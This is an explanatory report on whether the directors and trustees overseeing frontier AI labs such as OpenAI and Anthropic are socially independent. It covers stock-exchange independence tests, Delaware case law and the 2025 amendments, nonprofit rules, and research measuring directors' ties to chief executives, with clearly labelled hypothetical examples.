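# Social independence of the directors and trustees who oversee frontier AI labs

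## What independent directors do and who oversees the AI labs

Frontier AI labs are the organisations that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Each has a board of directors that can replace its managers. OpenAI has also set up a committee, and Anthropic a trust, to help oversee safety. The labs describe many of the people on these bodies as independent. Roughly, a person is independent if they have no tie to the company or its leaders strong enough to sway their decisions about either. Such ties may be financial, but they may also come from friendship, a shared career or membership of the same small professional world.

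A job change at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shows how close an AI lab's overseers can be to the people they oversee. Most of Anthropic's directors are elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. He stepped down to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, a move Anthropic announced in August. He now reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (2026). Amodei also chairs the board. A trustee who might want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it, though Cuéllar's move is not evidence that he was lenient with the company as a trustee.

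### What a board does

A board sits between a company's owners and its managers. The directors choose the chief executive and oversee the leadership team, which hires and manages everyone else. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a start-up's board hires and fires senior managers, approves pay, stock options and budgets, and guides long-range decisions such as whether to sell the business.

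Most of that list is monitoring, which means checking, questioning and if necessary stopping or replacing management. The guidance is advising. Directors share their knowledge and contacts with managers, who can ignore the advice. The same directors usually do both, often in the same meeting. Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model two months early. A director might advise on which customers should have it first. The same director would also monitor the decision by asking which tests the company would have to skip, and may vote no.

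A board's two jobs, advising management and overseeing it, can interfere with each other. Directors give the most useful advice when the chief executive shares unfinished plans and bad news, but a chief executive who expects the board to use bad news against management will share less of it. A director whom the chief executive likes and trusts may therefore learn more but object less. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a role in both jobs. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company as outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a group of experts in AI and ethics with a growing power to elect directors. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said it expected the board to answer to the trustees and benefit from their insights.

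Companies appoint outsiders to their boards partly because managers cannot credibly judge their own work. Investors also ask for board seats, which Fan and Nguyen note are one concrete way for a venture capital firm to reduce the risk of buying into a start-up. These directors are outside management but have a large interest of their own in its decisions. Outsiders matter most when a leader is on both sides of a deal. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability, discussed one such deal, the merger of SpaceX and xAI, both controlled by Elon Musk. At public companies, a special committee of independent directors would ordinarily have overseen such a deal, with outside advisers and a shareholder vote.

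Legally, an independent director is a board member who passes a legal or stock exchange test for having no material ties to the company or its management. The tests differ, and the outcome can depend heavily on who applies them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires most directors of OpenAI's commercial company to be independent. This excludes employees, managers and anyone with a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The board itself decides whether a relationship could do so.

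### The problem of delegation

Shareholders in a large company cannot read its contracts or test its products, so they leave that work to managers, who know more than they do and have interests of their own. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, where the principal is the person for whom the work is done and the agent is the person who does it. The usual remedy is a board of directors to oversee the managers. But directors are agents too, and shareholders have little way of knowing whether they question the chief executive hard or simply agree.

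The second case is awkward because directors depend on the people they oversee, first of all for information. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. An outside committee that wants to question that decision has to start largely from what the company's own staff have found and written down. The California Attorney General evidently thought this important enough for a separate clause. It allows the chair of OpenAI's safety committee to attend every meeting of the commercial company's board, and requires that the chair receive everything the board regularly receives, along with any other material the board gets on safety and security. The clause keeps the chair as well informed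 as the board, but does less to ensure that the board learns what the laboratory's staff know.

Directors who want another term also depend on the people who nominate and elect them, and in many companies the chief executive has a say in nominations. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones, so on paper a trustee's reappointment depends on fellow trustees and not on management. At a company with a dominant shareholder, directors depend on that shareholder to keep their seats.

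Standing, meaning reputation, invitations, introductions and later jobs, is by far the hardest of these to document. A director known for making trouble may wait longer for another board seat, and nobody will record the reason.

### For whom the overseer acts

In an ordinary company the directors act for the shareholders. Only shareholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. Lawyers argue over how far a board may favour customers or the general public at the shareholders' expense. In its 2023 account, Anthropic set that argument aside and observed that all the main ways of holding directors accountable push them towards the shareholders' financial interests.

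A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholder returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The PBC form does not change who can hold directors to account, because a person harmed by a model still has no vote on the board. Anthropic said it created the trust because of this gap. The trust holds a special class of stock that can elect directors but has no claim on profits, so the trust does not gain when the share price rises.

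A nonprofit has no owners. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company, owe their duties to the organisation, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Delaware law makes the state's attorney general the representative of those beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The beneficiaries cannot attend meetings or vote directors out, so they depend on one state official, who has many other duties, to notice when something is wrong.

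OpenAI's commercial company is a PBC, but on safety and security its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has followed the restructuring critically, calls this the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured from the company in 2025. But the rule gives outsiders no way to know what a director had in mind when voting.

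Across these forms, a public purpose may not be enough to restrain a lab by itself. Shareholders with votes and money at stake can at least try to watch their directors. The wider and vaguer the group that an overseer serves, the less that group can do, and the more depends on the overseer. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that giving such powers to five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

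### Ties and the networks they form

A financial tie is a link through money. A director whose law firm drafts the company's contracts has one, because the firm could lose a client if the chief executive takes offence. A social tie is a non-financial link between two people, such as friendship, a shared school, a former workplace or a common close associate. Two people who shared a student flat and whose families still take holidays together have one. An interlock is a link between two organisations in which one person sits on both boards, or executives sit on each other's boards. If the heads of a bank and a building firm sit on each other's boards, each helps set the other's pay.

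One relationship can be all of these at once, and none of them proves bias, since many people vote against their friends. Financial ties produce invoices and share registers, but friendship produces little that a stranger can look up, so the public record will always understate social ties.

A director's ties at an AI lab can be to the founders' network or to the network of investors and business partners. The founders' network consists of friends, former colleagues and people who have served on the boards of a founder's other ventures. Fan and Nguyen describe as insular the venture capital firms and large technology companies whose interwoven investments in the leading AI start-ups connect them. One person can belong to both networks. Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director since 2010, also sits on the boards of Musk's companies Neuralink and The Boring Company, and runs an investment firm, Valor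 Equity Partners. Business Reporter puts SpaceX's related-party debt tied to Valor at about $9 billion at the end of March 2026.

AI safety researchers and their funders form a small professional community, a less familiar kind of network that ordinary corporate law had no reason to consider. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, was among the first trustees of Anthropic's trust in 2023. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company, Anthropic's chief rival. Such appointments make sense because few people outside the field can tell a good test for dangerous capabilities from a bad one. But overseers from this community may share the labs' assumptions about which risks matter, or may have to judge the work of old colleagues.

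A director who is distant from one network may still be close to another. An investor's representative, for example, may readily confront a founder over wasted money but be much less willing to hold back a profitable product. Anthropic (2026) describes its trustees as independent of management and investors and says they hold no equity. Having no equity is a real safeguard against a financial motive, but it doesn't rule out social ties to managers or investors.

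### The oversight bodies compared

From here on, "oversight body" means any board, committee or trust with a formal duty to check a lab's decisions on safety. In the table below, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a separate oversight body. For the other four labs, the table lists the company's top board, which has authority over AI along with everything else the company does. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the table lists the boards of those parent companies.

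| Lab | Body | Who appoints it | Formal power over safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's board | Can require safeguards and halt a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would allow it |
| OpenAI | Board of the commercial company | The Foundation's board, which can also remove directors | Oversees management; may consider only the mission on safety and security |
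| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Sitting trustees; Anthropic's board chose the first five | Elects and removes four of seven directors; receives advance notice of certain major actions |
| Anthropic | Board of directors | The trust elects four; shareholders elect three, with 50.1% of those votes in the founders' hands | Oversees management; must balance returns, public purpose and the interests of those affected |
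| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board | Alphabet's shareholders | General authority over management |
| Meta | Meta's board | Shareholders, with most votes in Mark Zuckerberg's hands | General authority over management |
| xAI | SpaceX's board | Shareholders, with most votes in Elon Musk's hands | General authority over management |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's board | Microsoft's shareholders | General authority over management |

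The OpenAI committee can tell the company to stop a model's release, while the Anthropic trust elects directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's certificate of incorporation shortly before the listing, notes that Anthropic must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could prevent such a step only through the directors they elect. Anthropic expected the trustees to concern themselves with extreme events and long-range questions, not daily business. One example is whether the company's leaders have good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before racing to market. In Stokel-Walker's reading, the prospectus does not make it immediately clear who has the last word on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model.

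Anthropic and SpaceX are both controlled companies, meaning listed companies in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Such companies may skip some independence rules. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the two companies in its headline, and their share classes are similar, but their boards are not. The Anthropic founders' votes can decide three of seven board seats, whereas Musk can decide every seat at SpaceX while holding a majority of the votes, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026). *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (Reuters, 2026) reported that SpaceX told investors it would not need a majority-independent board or independent pay and nominations committees, only a fully independent audit committee. Removing Musk as chief executive or chairman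 requires a vote of a share class that Musk controls. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), critics among pension fund overseers concluded that "as a mathematical matter" Musk would have to vote for the dismissal.

A director's friendships are secondary on a board like that, because Musk could remove even a complete stranger at will. They matter more at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the rules give real power to people the chief executive cannot simply vote out.

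## What law and stock exchanges count as independence

American stock exchanges look mainly at employment, money and family ties when defining independence, and leave other relationships to the judgement of the company's own board, so even the founder's closest friend can count as an independent director. Judges in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both incorporated, also consider friendship and gratitude, but usually only after someone has sued. They then decide the narrower question of whether a particular director could judge a particular person fairly on a particular decision.

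### The stock exchange tests

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq each start with fixed disqualifications, known as bright lines. A director who crosses one cannot count as independent, whatever the rest of the board thinks. The NYSE's bright lines are in section 303A of its manual for listed companies (NYSE, 2026), and Nasdaq's are in its Rule 5605.

| Tie | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
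| Employment | The director worked for the company, or a relative was one of its executive officers, in the last three years | The same |
| Pay | The director or a relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the last three years, leaving aside board fees and pensions | The same amount and period |
| Business dealings | The director works for, or a relative is an executive officer of, a firm whose payments to or from the company in any of the last three fiscal years exceeded $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater | The director or a relative is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organisation whose payments to or from the company, this fiscal year or in the last three, exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater |
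| Audit | The director works for the company's audit firm, or worked on its audit in the last three years | The director is a partner in the audit firm, or worked on the audit in the last three years |
| Setting each other's pay | In the last three years, the director or a relative was an executive officer of another company while one of this company's executives sat on its pay committee | Much the same |

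The NYSE counts a director's spouse, parents, children, siblings and in-laws as family, along with anyone else who shares the director's home, apart from domestic staff. This includes flatmates but not close friends who live elsewhere.

The NYSE's bright-line tests have gaps. The limit on business dealings applies only to a director's current employer, so someone who left a major supplier last month can pass. Past service as interim chief executive does not disqualify a director. Owning a large block of shares does not either, because the NYSE's concern is independence from management. A venture capitalist whose fortune depends on a lab's growth may therefore count as independent.

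A director who passes the bright-line tests still needs the board's approval. Under the NYSE rule, the board must affirmatively find that the director has no material relationship with the company, either directly or through another organisation. The exchange tells boards to consider all relevant circumstances, and its examples include commercial, banking, consulting, legal, charitable and family relationships. The list is open-ended but does not mention friendship. Nasdaq's wording fits friendship more easily because it covers any relationship that the board believes would interfere with independent judgement.

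NYSE rules address personal relationships more explicitly for pay advisers than for directors. Before a pay committee hires an adviser, it must consider any "business or personal relationship" between the adviser and the company's executives, though it may still hire the adviser. No equivalent rule requires a board to consider a director's personal relationship with the chief executive, although for pay committee members the board must consider affiliations that create a direct relationship with senior management.

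The board makes the final decision on whether a director is independent, which is practical because no exchange could write a rule for every relationship. But directors are judging their own colleagues, often with the chief executive in the room. They have little reason to embarrass a colleague over a friendship that everyone already knows about.

### Audit committees and controlled companies

The audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts and its outside auditor, has a stricter test. Rule 10A-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, bars committee members from taking any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company beyond their pay as directors. A director who earned $100,000 a year as a consultant to the company would be under the exchanges' $120,000 limit but could not sit on the audit committee. The rule also excludes anyone affiliated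 with the company, such as a shareholder who controls it. The NYSE requires the committee to have at least three members, all of them independent and able to read financial statements.

The strictest independence rule in American listing standards is meant to protect companies' financial reporting. Neither the NYSE nor Nasdaq requires a product safety committee or sets a specific independence test for members of one.

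The NYSE and Nasdaq do not require controlled companies, where one holder or group has more than 50% of the votes for directors, to have a majority-independent board or independent committees for nominations and pay. The audit committee rule still applies, and the company must disclose that it is using the exemption. If the controlling holder or group's share of the votes later falls to half or below, the company has a year to appoint a majority of independent directors.

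The exemption suits an ordinary company better than one whose directors are also supposed to protect the public. Investors who dislike the arrangement can decline to buy shares, but people exposed to a dangerous product don't have that choice.

### How Delaware judges decide

Delaware's statutes contain little about how directors must behave. Directors' duties of care and loyalty come from case law, as Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains. Judges have also developed the law on independence through individual cases, ruling on one relationship at a time.

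Many of these rulings come from derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on behalf of the company, often against the company's own leaders. The claim belongs to the company, so the board would normally decide whether to pursue it. To take that decision away from the board, the shareholder must give reasons to doubt that enough of the directors could decide impartially. In a case about The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), the state's specialist business court, required such reasons for four of the eight directors.

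The current test comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a suit against Facebook's directors. A judge assesses each director separately. A director cannot fairly consider the claim if he or she gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone in either position. The shareholders lost because their complaint did not show that enough directors lacked independence from Mark Zuckerberg.

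At this stage, the shareholder must set out specific facts before gaining any right to question witnesses. Shareholders can ask to inspect some company records first, but friendships rarely appear in them. Winning at this stage lets the case go on but does not prove that a director was biased.

In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that friendship alone does not rebut the presumption that a director is independent. A shareholder in Martha Stewart's media company had sued Stewart over the damage from her sale of shares in another company, ImClone. Stewart held about 94% of the votes, and the complaint described directors who were her friends, moved in her social circles and had attended the same wedding. To rebut the presumption, the shareholder would also have needed facts suggesting that a director would rather risk his or her reputation than the relationship with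 Stewart.

A year earlier, *In re Oracle* had reached the opposite result on ties that look weaker, largely because the other side had the burden of proof. Shareholders had accused Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and other insiders of selling shares before bad news became public. Oracle's board set up a special litigation committee, a small group of directors with the power to investigate the claims and seek their dismissal. Its two members were Stanford professors. One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee members. Another accused director was a large donor to the university, and Ellison had given it millions and was discussing further donations.

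The committee investigated and asked the court to end the suit. In Delaware such a committee must prove its independence, and the judge, Leo Strine, held that it had failed to do so. Both professors had tenure, so neither needed Ellison's money or goodwill to keep a job. But Strine reasoned that people also care about colleagues, institutions and standing, and wrote that "homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus". He did not find that the professors had acted in bad faith. In 2004, with more evidence before him, he ruled for Ellison on the trading claims, so the committee may have been right about those claims despite failing to prove its independence.

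Three Delaware Supreme Court rulings after *Oracle* and *Beam* show that shareholders can win on personal ties even when the director does not have to prove independence, provided the facts are unusual enough.

In *Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez* (2015), shareholders challenged a $78 million deal between a listed energy company and a private company owned by the Sanchez family. Two of the listed company's five directors already had conflicts of interest, so the outcome depended on whether a third, Alan Jackson, was independent. Jackson had been a close friend of the chairman, A.R. Sanchez Jr., for 50 years, and his main job was at a subsidiary of a bank where Sanchez was a director and the largest shareholder. The lower court considered the friendship and the job separately and found neither enough to cast doubt on his independence. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed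 because a judge has to consider a director's ties together.

In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), shareholders in the games company Zynga sued over shares that its founder, Mark Pincus, and other insiders sold before the price fell. The court doubted the independence of one director because she and her husband owned a private plane with Pincus. It inferred a very close friendship, since few people share such an expensive asset and doing so takes constant cooperation. It also doubted the independence of two directors from a venture capital firm, whom Zynga's board had not classed as independent under Nasdaq's rules. A board's finding that a director fails the exchange test is therefore useful evidence for a shareholder.

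*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the closest case to safety oversight at an AI lab. Shareholders sued the managers and directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, after a 2015 listeria outbreak linked to the company killed three people. The central tie was the gratitude of one director, W.J. Rankin, to the family that ran Blue Bell. He had started as an assistant to the chief executive's father and had risen to finance chief over 28 years at the company. The family had also led a campaign for a donation to a local college, which named a building after Rankin.

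The lower court was reassured that Rankin had once voted against the chief executive, Paul Kruse, on whether one person should be both chairman and chief executive. The Supreme Court disagreed, because voting against someone on a governance question is much easier than agreeing to sue a member of the family that made your career. The court also found that the complaint supported an inference that the board had made no good-faith effort to monitor food safety, which it called "mission critical". The directors had no safety committee and no regular process for hearing about contamination. Directors with no personal ties to the Kruse family could have failed in the same way.

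### The 2025 amendments

Delaware changed the rules on 25 March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), many observers saw the law as an attempt to keep companies that were considering leaving the state after court decisions there. The best known of those decisions was the 2024 trial ruling in *Tornetta v. Musk* against Elon Musk's pay at Tesla.

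Delaware rewrote section 144 of its corporate code, which protects certain deals involving conflicted directors or controlling shareholders from being overturned in court. If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, judges must now presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. The statute describes this presumption as "heightened", as quoted in Duane Morris' *Court of Chancery Provides First Interpretation of DGCL Section 144(d)(2)'s Heightened Director*. A shareholder can overcome it only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does.

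Friendship can still count as a material relationship under the statute, which defines the term to include family, financial, professional, employment "or other" ties that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity. But an exchange finding of independence triggers the presumption, which now makes friendship harder to prove in court, even though the finding may have involved no serious look at friendship. The statute also provides that a director's nomination by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence of a conflict.

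Judges have read the presumption broadly. In *Ayers v. Foley*, decided in June 2026, a shareholder of the title insurer Fidelity National Financial sued its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption* explains that the court applied the presumption to derivative suits generally, not only to the protected deals, and read the word "substantial" as setting a higher bar than earlier law. Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened* notes, however, that directors who award themselves pay must still be ready to show that it was fair.

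Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Dodiya v. Franklin*, applied the presumption to ties like those common among technology companies. The case concerned the sale of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker, to a company controlled by the chief executive's father, the investor Martin Franklin. One director, Ira Lamel, had spent 12 years as finance chief at a company led by Whole Earth's executive chairman, Irwin Simon, and had earned at least $12 million there. Will found these facts specific but insubstantial, because the business relationship had ended in 2014, a decade before the sale. She also found that another director, Michael Goss, did not have strong enough ties to Martin Franklin to overcome the presumption, although Goss sat on the board of one of Franklin's other companies for about $169,000 a year and had joined him in a failed venture.

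The new law may not have affected the result for Lamel at all, since Will cited older Delaware cases in which a past business relationship was also insufficient. Blue Bell's shareholders made stronger allegations, as their complaint tied Rankin's whole rise to one family and included the building. The 2025 presumption would not have applied to Blue Bell, which was a private company, and would not apply to any AI lab without listed shares.

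Most of Whole Earth's directors counted as disinterested, but the court still scrutinized the board's conduct. The chief executive had secretly sent a confidential valuation to his father's firm and then refused to sign a promise not to share more. The board suspended him, but later sent him confidential papers and let him attend a meeting that covered the sale. Will held that this could amount to gross negligence, so the deal lost its statutory protection at this stage of the case. She still dismissed the claims against every director except the chief executive and Simon, who had secretly negotiated a $1.4 million consulting agreement.

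On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected a constitutional challenge to Senate Bill 21. Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, had sued over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. He argued that the law unlawfully curtailed the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out existing claims, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Validity of DGCL Amendments*. Academic commentators had raised the first objection while the bill was under debate, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026). The ruling means that the law also covers past deals, except those already in litigation by 17 February 2025.

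The court's decision established only that legislators had the power to make the change. The main argument for making it is predictability. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) points to the uncertainty after *In re Match Group*, a 2024 decision that widened judges' review of deals with controlling shareholders. A company that follows the exchange's rules can now better predict whether a court will consider its directors independent. Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented Delaware in the challenge, notes that business groups and state officials also wanted to protect the fees that the state collects from companies incorporated there. That may be a good reason for Delaware to act, but it has no bearing on whether the new test identifies compromised directors.

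The first objection to the law is that it could end suits too early. In *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*, Saul Ewing expects more suits to end before shareholders can obtain most of the evidence. This protects companies from weak claims but also ends some strong ones whose best evidence is private. Senate Bill 21 made that evidence harder to get by limiting the records shareholders may inspect before suing, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders may still inspect directors' independence questionnaires, but a questionnaire based on exchange rules may not cover friendships.

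### Interested directors in nonprofits

Nonprofit law matters here because the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company. Nonprofit rules are mainly meant to stop insiders from taking a charity's money. In California, at most 49% of the directors of a public benefit nonprofit may be "interested persons", meaning people the organisation has paid in the past year for work other than serving as a director, and those people's close relatives. The cap applies to charities incorporated in California, but the Foundation is incorporated in Delaware.

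If a charity overpays an insider, the insider owes a 25% federal tax on the excess, and far more if he or she does not return it. The charity can protect itself by having directors without a conflict of interest approve the payment, compare it with similar payments elsewhere and record their reasons. On Form 990, the annual return that most large charities file, a director generally counts as independent if he or she is not a paid officer or employee, received no more than $10,000 as a contractor and had no reportable dealings with the charity, either personally or through family. The form also includes a question about family and business relationships among the directors, but none about friendship.

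Directors of a nonprofit owe it a duty of loyalty, and a director who put a friend's interests first would breach that duty. But a nonprofit has no shareholders to bring a suit like the one in *Sanchez*, so normally only the attorney general or another director could take a dispute over a director's friendships to court.

### One friend of the founder under each test

Suppose a computer scientist called Marsh joins the board of an AI lab. She worked with its founder for six years at a university, they have taken holidays together ever since, and the founder gave a speech at her wedding. Marsh owns no shares in the lab, receives only the standard director's fee, has no relatives working there and does no business with it.

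Marsh passes the NYSE's bright-line tests. Her friendship is with the founder, not the company, so the board can easily find that she has no material relationship with the company. Nasdaq's wording gives the other directors more reason to discuss the friendship, but their opinion still decides whether she counts as independent. If she had worked with the founder at the lab, she would have to wait three years after leaving to qualify. She also meets the independence test for the audit committee. At a controlled company, she could join the board without passing any of these tests, as long as she stayed off the audit committee.

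A shareholder who sued the founder in Delaware would probably fail to disqualify Marsh. The holidays and the wedding speech resemble the facts in *Beam*, and if the lab's shares were listed, the 2025 presumption would make disqualifying her even harder. Joint ownership of a holiday house might change the result, as joint ownership of a plane did in *Sandys*, and so might evidence that Marsh owed the founder her career.

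Her position would be much weaker if the board put her on a special litigation committee to investigate the founder. She would then have to prove her independence, which the professors in *Oracle* failed to do even though their ties were more distant. It is unclear whether the 2025 presumption would help her there, because *Ayers* and *Dodiya* concerned what a shareholder must put in a complaint.

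The exchange tests apply only to a company's directors, so they would not cover Marsh if she became a trustee of a body like Anthropic's trust. On the board of a nonprofit like the OpenAI Foundation, she would not be an interested director. The charity would count her as independent on its tax return and would not have to disclose the wedding there.

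## How social ties to the chief executive are measured and what they do to monitoring

A stock exchange filing would list Marsh, the founder's old friend, as an independent director without mentioning the friendship. To count directors like her, researchers search biographies for schools, employers and clubs that a director shares with the chief executive. They mostly find that companies with many such directors treat their chief executives more favourably, though the evidence is much firmer for some outcomes than for others.

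Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, built a measure of social ties by hand for the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, covering 1996 to 2005. They checked whether each director shared a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry with the chief executive. People with these things in common tend to meet more often and understand each other more easily, which sociologists call homophily. A match makes a friendship more likely, but the two people may never have met.

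Hwang and Kim found that 87% of the boards had a majority of independent directors by the usual standard, which covers only financial and family ties. When they also counted directors with social ties to the chief executive as not independent, the figure fell to 62%.

In 2000, ten of the 13 directors of Cardinal Health, a drug distributor, were independent by the usual standard. One of the ten came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job at his own firm. Another had studied the same subject as the chief executive at the same university. Three more had ties of this kind. Excluding these five directors leaves only five independent directors out of 13, which is less than a majority.

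The two directors described in most detail each matched the chief executive on two of the five points. A director is socially independent if they have no qualifying social tie, under a stated measure, to the person they oversee. One match is weaker evidence of a tie than two, so a researcher has to decide how many matches are enough to qualify. On a small committee, that decision can reverse the result.

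### Scoring an invented safety committee

A hypothetical AI lab has a safety committee of five members. Its chief executive grew up in Ohio, studied computer science at a large state university, never served in the military and has worked in software ever since. The committee's score is the share of members who have no qualifying tie to the chief executive, based on Hwang and Kim's five kinds of tie.

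| Member | In common with the chief executive | Ties | If one tie disqualifies | If two ties disqualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor, a software engineer | Discipline and industry | 2 | Not independent | Not independent |
| Lindqvist, a lawyer | University, 20 years apart | 1 | Not independent | Independent |
| Rao, a professor of computer science | Discipline | 1 | Not independent | Independent |
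| Haines, a doctor | Nothing on the list | 0 | Independent | Independent |
| Castillo, a retired judge | Nothing on the list | 0 | Independent | Independent |
| **Score** | | | **40%** | **80%** |

The five members lack an independent majority under the one-tie rule, but four of them count as independent under the two-tie rule. Each member accounts for 20 percentage points, so the two-tie score would drop from 80% to 60% if someone discovered that Rao also grew up in Ohio.

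Now suppose that Okafor has never met the chief executive, while Haines and the chief executive have gone sailing together every summer for years. The true score is then 80%. The two-tie rule also gives 80%, but only because it makes two errors that cancel out, counting Okafor as socially dependent and Haines as independent.

Chance matches like Okafor's are common. If a stranger has a 10% chance of matching the chief executive on each of the five points, and the matches are unrelated to each other, the probability of no match is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The one-tie rule would disqualify about 41% of strangers, and the two-tie rule about 8%.

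The problem is worse on a safety committee, because it needs people who understand AI. If each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of sharing the chief executive's discipline and a 50% chance of sharing the industry, with the other three chances still at 10%, then on a committee made up entirely of strangers the one-tie rule would disqualify 82% of members on average and the two-tie rule 39%. Discipline and industry also tend to go together, since many people who study computer science go on to work in software, so the two-tie rule would disqualify even more.

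Some of the 25 points between Hwang and Kim's two figures are presumably chance matches too. Missed friendships like the one with Haines cause the opposite error, so it is hard to say whether 62% is too high or too low. If the measure mixes up friends and strangers at random, their other results will understate any difference in how the two groups of directors behave.

In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, Fracassi and Tate (2012) count four kinds of tie between a director and the chief executive, and they require some sign of contact to reduce chance matches. A shared university counts only if the two graduated within a year of each other, and a shared club or charity counts only if both were officers or directors of it. The other two kinds are a past job at the same company and a current position together at another company, usually as directors. The data cover 20,189 directors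 at 2,083 companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American listed companies, between 2000 and 2007.

About 16% of the directors in the sample had at least one tie to the chief executive. The most common ties were through past jobs (9%), followed by clubs and charities (7%) and school (0.5%). Under these rules, Haines's friendship with the chief executive doesn't count as a tie unless they also help to run the sailing club, and nobody else on the invented committee has a tie.

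Some boards have many more ties to the chief executive than average. At the bank Citi, 56% of the directors had ties to the chief executive, Sandy Weill, in 2001. Several of those ties came from jobs at Travelers, an insurer that had merged with Citi, so they were partly a result of the merger.

Biographies also leave out social contact after a director joins the board. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) by NACD, an American directors' association, about 31% of boards reported attending social events with the chief executive outside board meetings in the past 12 to 18 months to strengthen the relationship. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist, told Carrier Management (2013) that such ties are inevitable on a board and that regulators would struggle to define them: "Is it one lunch a week, is it two lunches?" Researchers, unlike regulators, can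 try several definitions and check whether the result holds.

### Pay and dismissal

Chief executives earned an average of $3.3 million a year less at companies where most directors were independent both socially and by the usual standard. That difference is about a quarter of the sample's average total pay of $12.8 million. Hwang and Kim found no significant difference in pay when they applied the usual standard alone.

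They also found that, among boards that met the usual standard, pay followed performance less closely where the directors had too many social ties to meet the stricter one, and the chief executive was less likely to lose the job over bad results. The finding about job loss bears directly on monitoring, because dismissal is a board's last resort when questions and warnings have failed. The audit committee seemed to matter for pay too, since chief executives received larger bonuses where its members were formally independent but socially tied to them. This may be because bonuses often depend on the profits that the committee is supposed to check.

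The pay gap may have an innocent explanation. A large and complicated company may have to pay its chief executive more, and may also want directors the chief executive trusts enough to discuss unfinished plans with. Hwang and Kim reply that companies with the extra pay later had worse operating performance, which would be surprising if the money had bought talent or good advice. This is a fair reply, but it's still possible that badly run companies both overpay their chief executives and fill their boards with friends.

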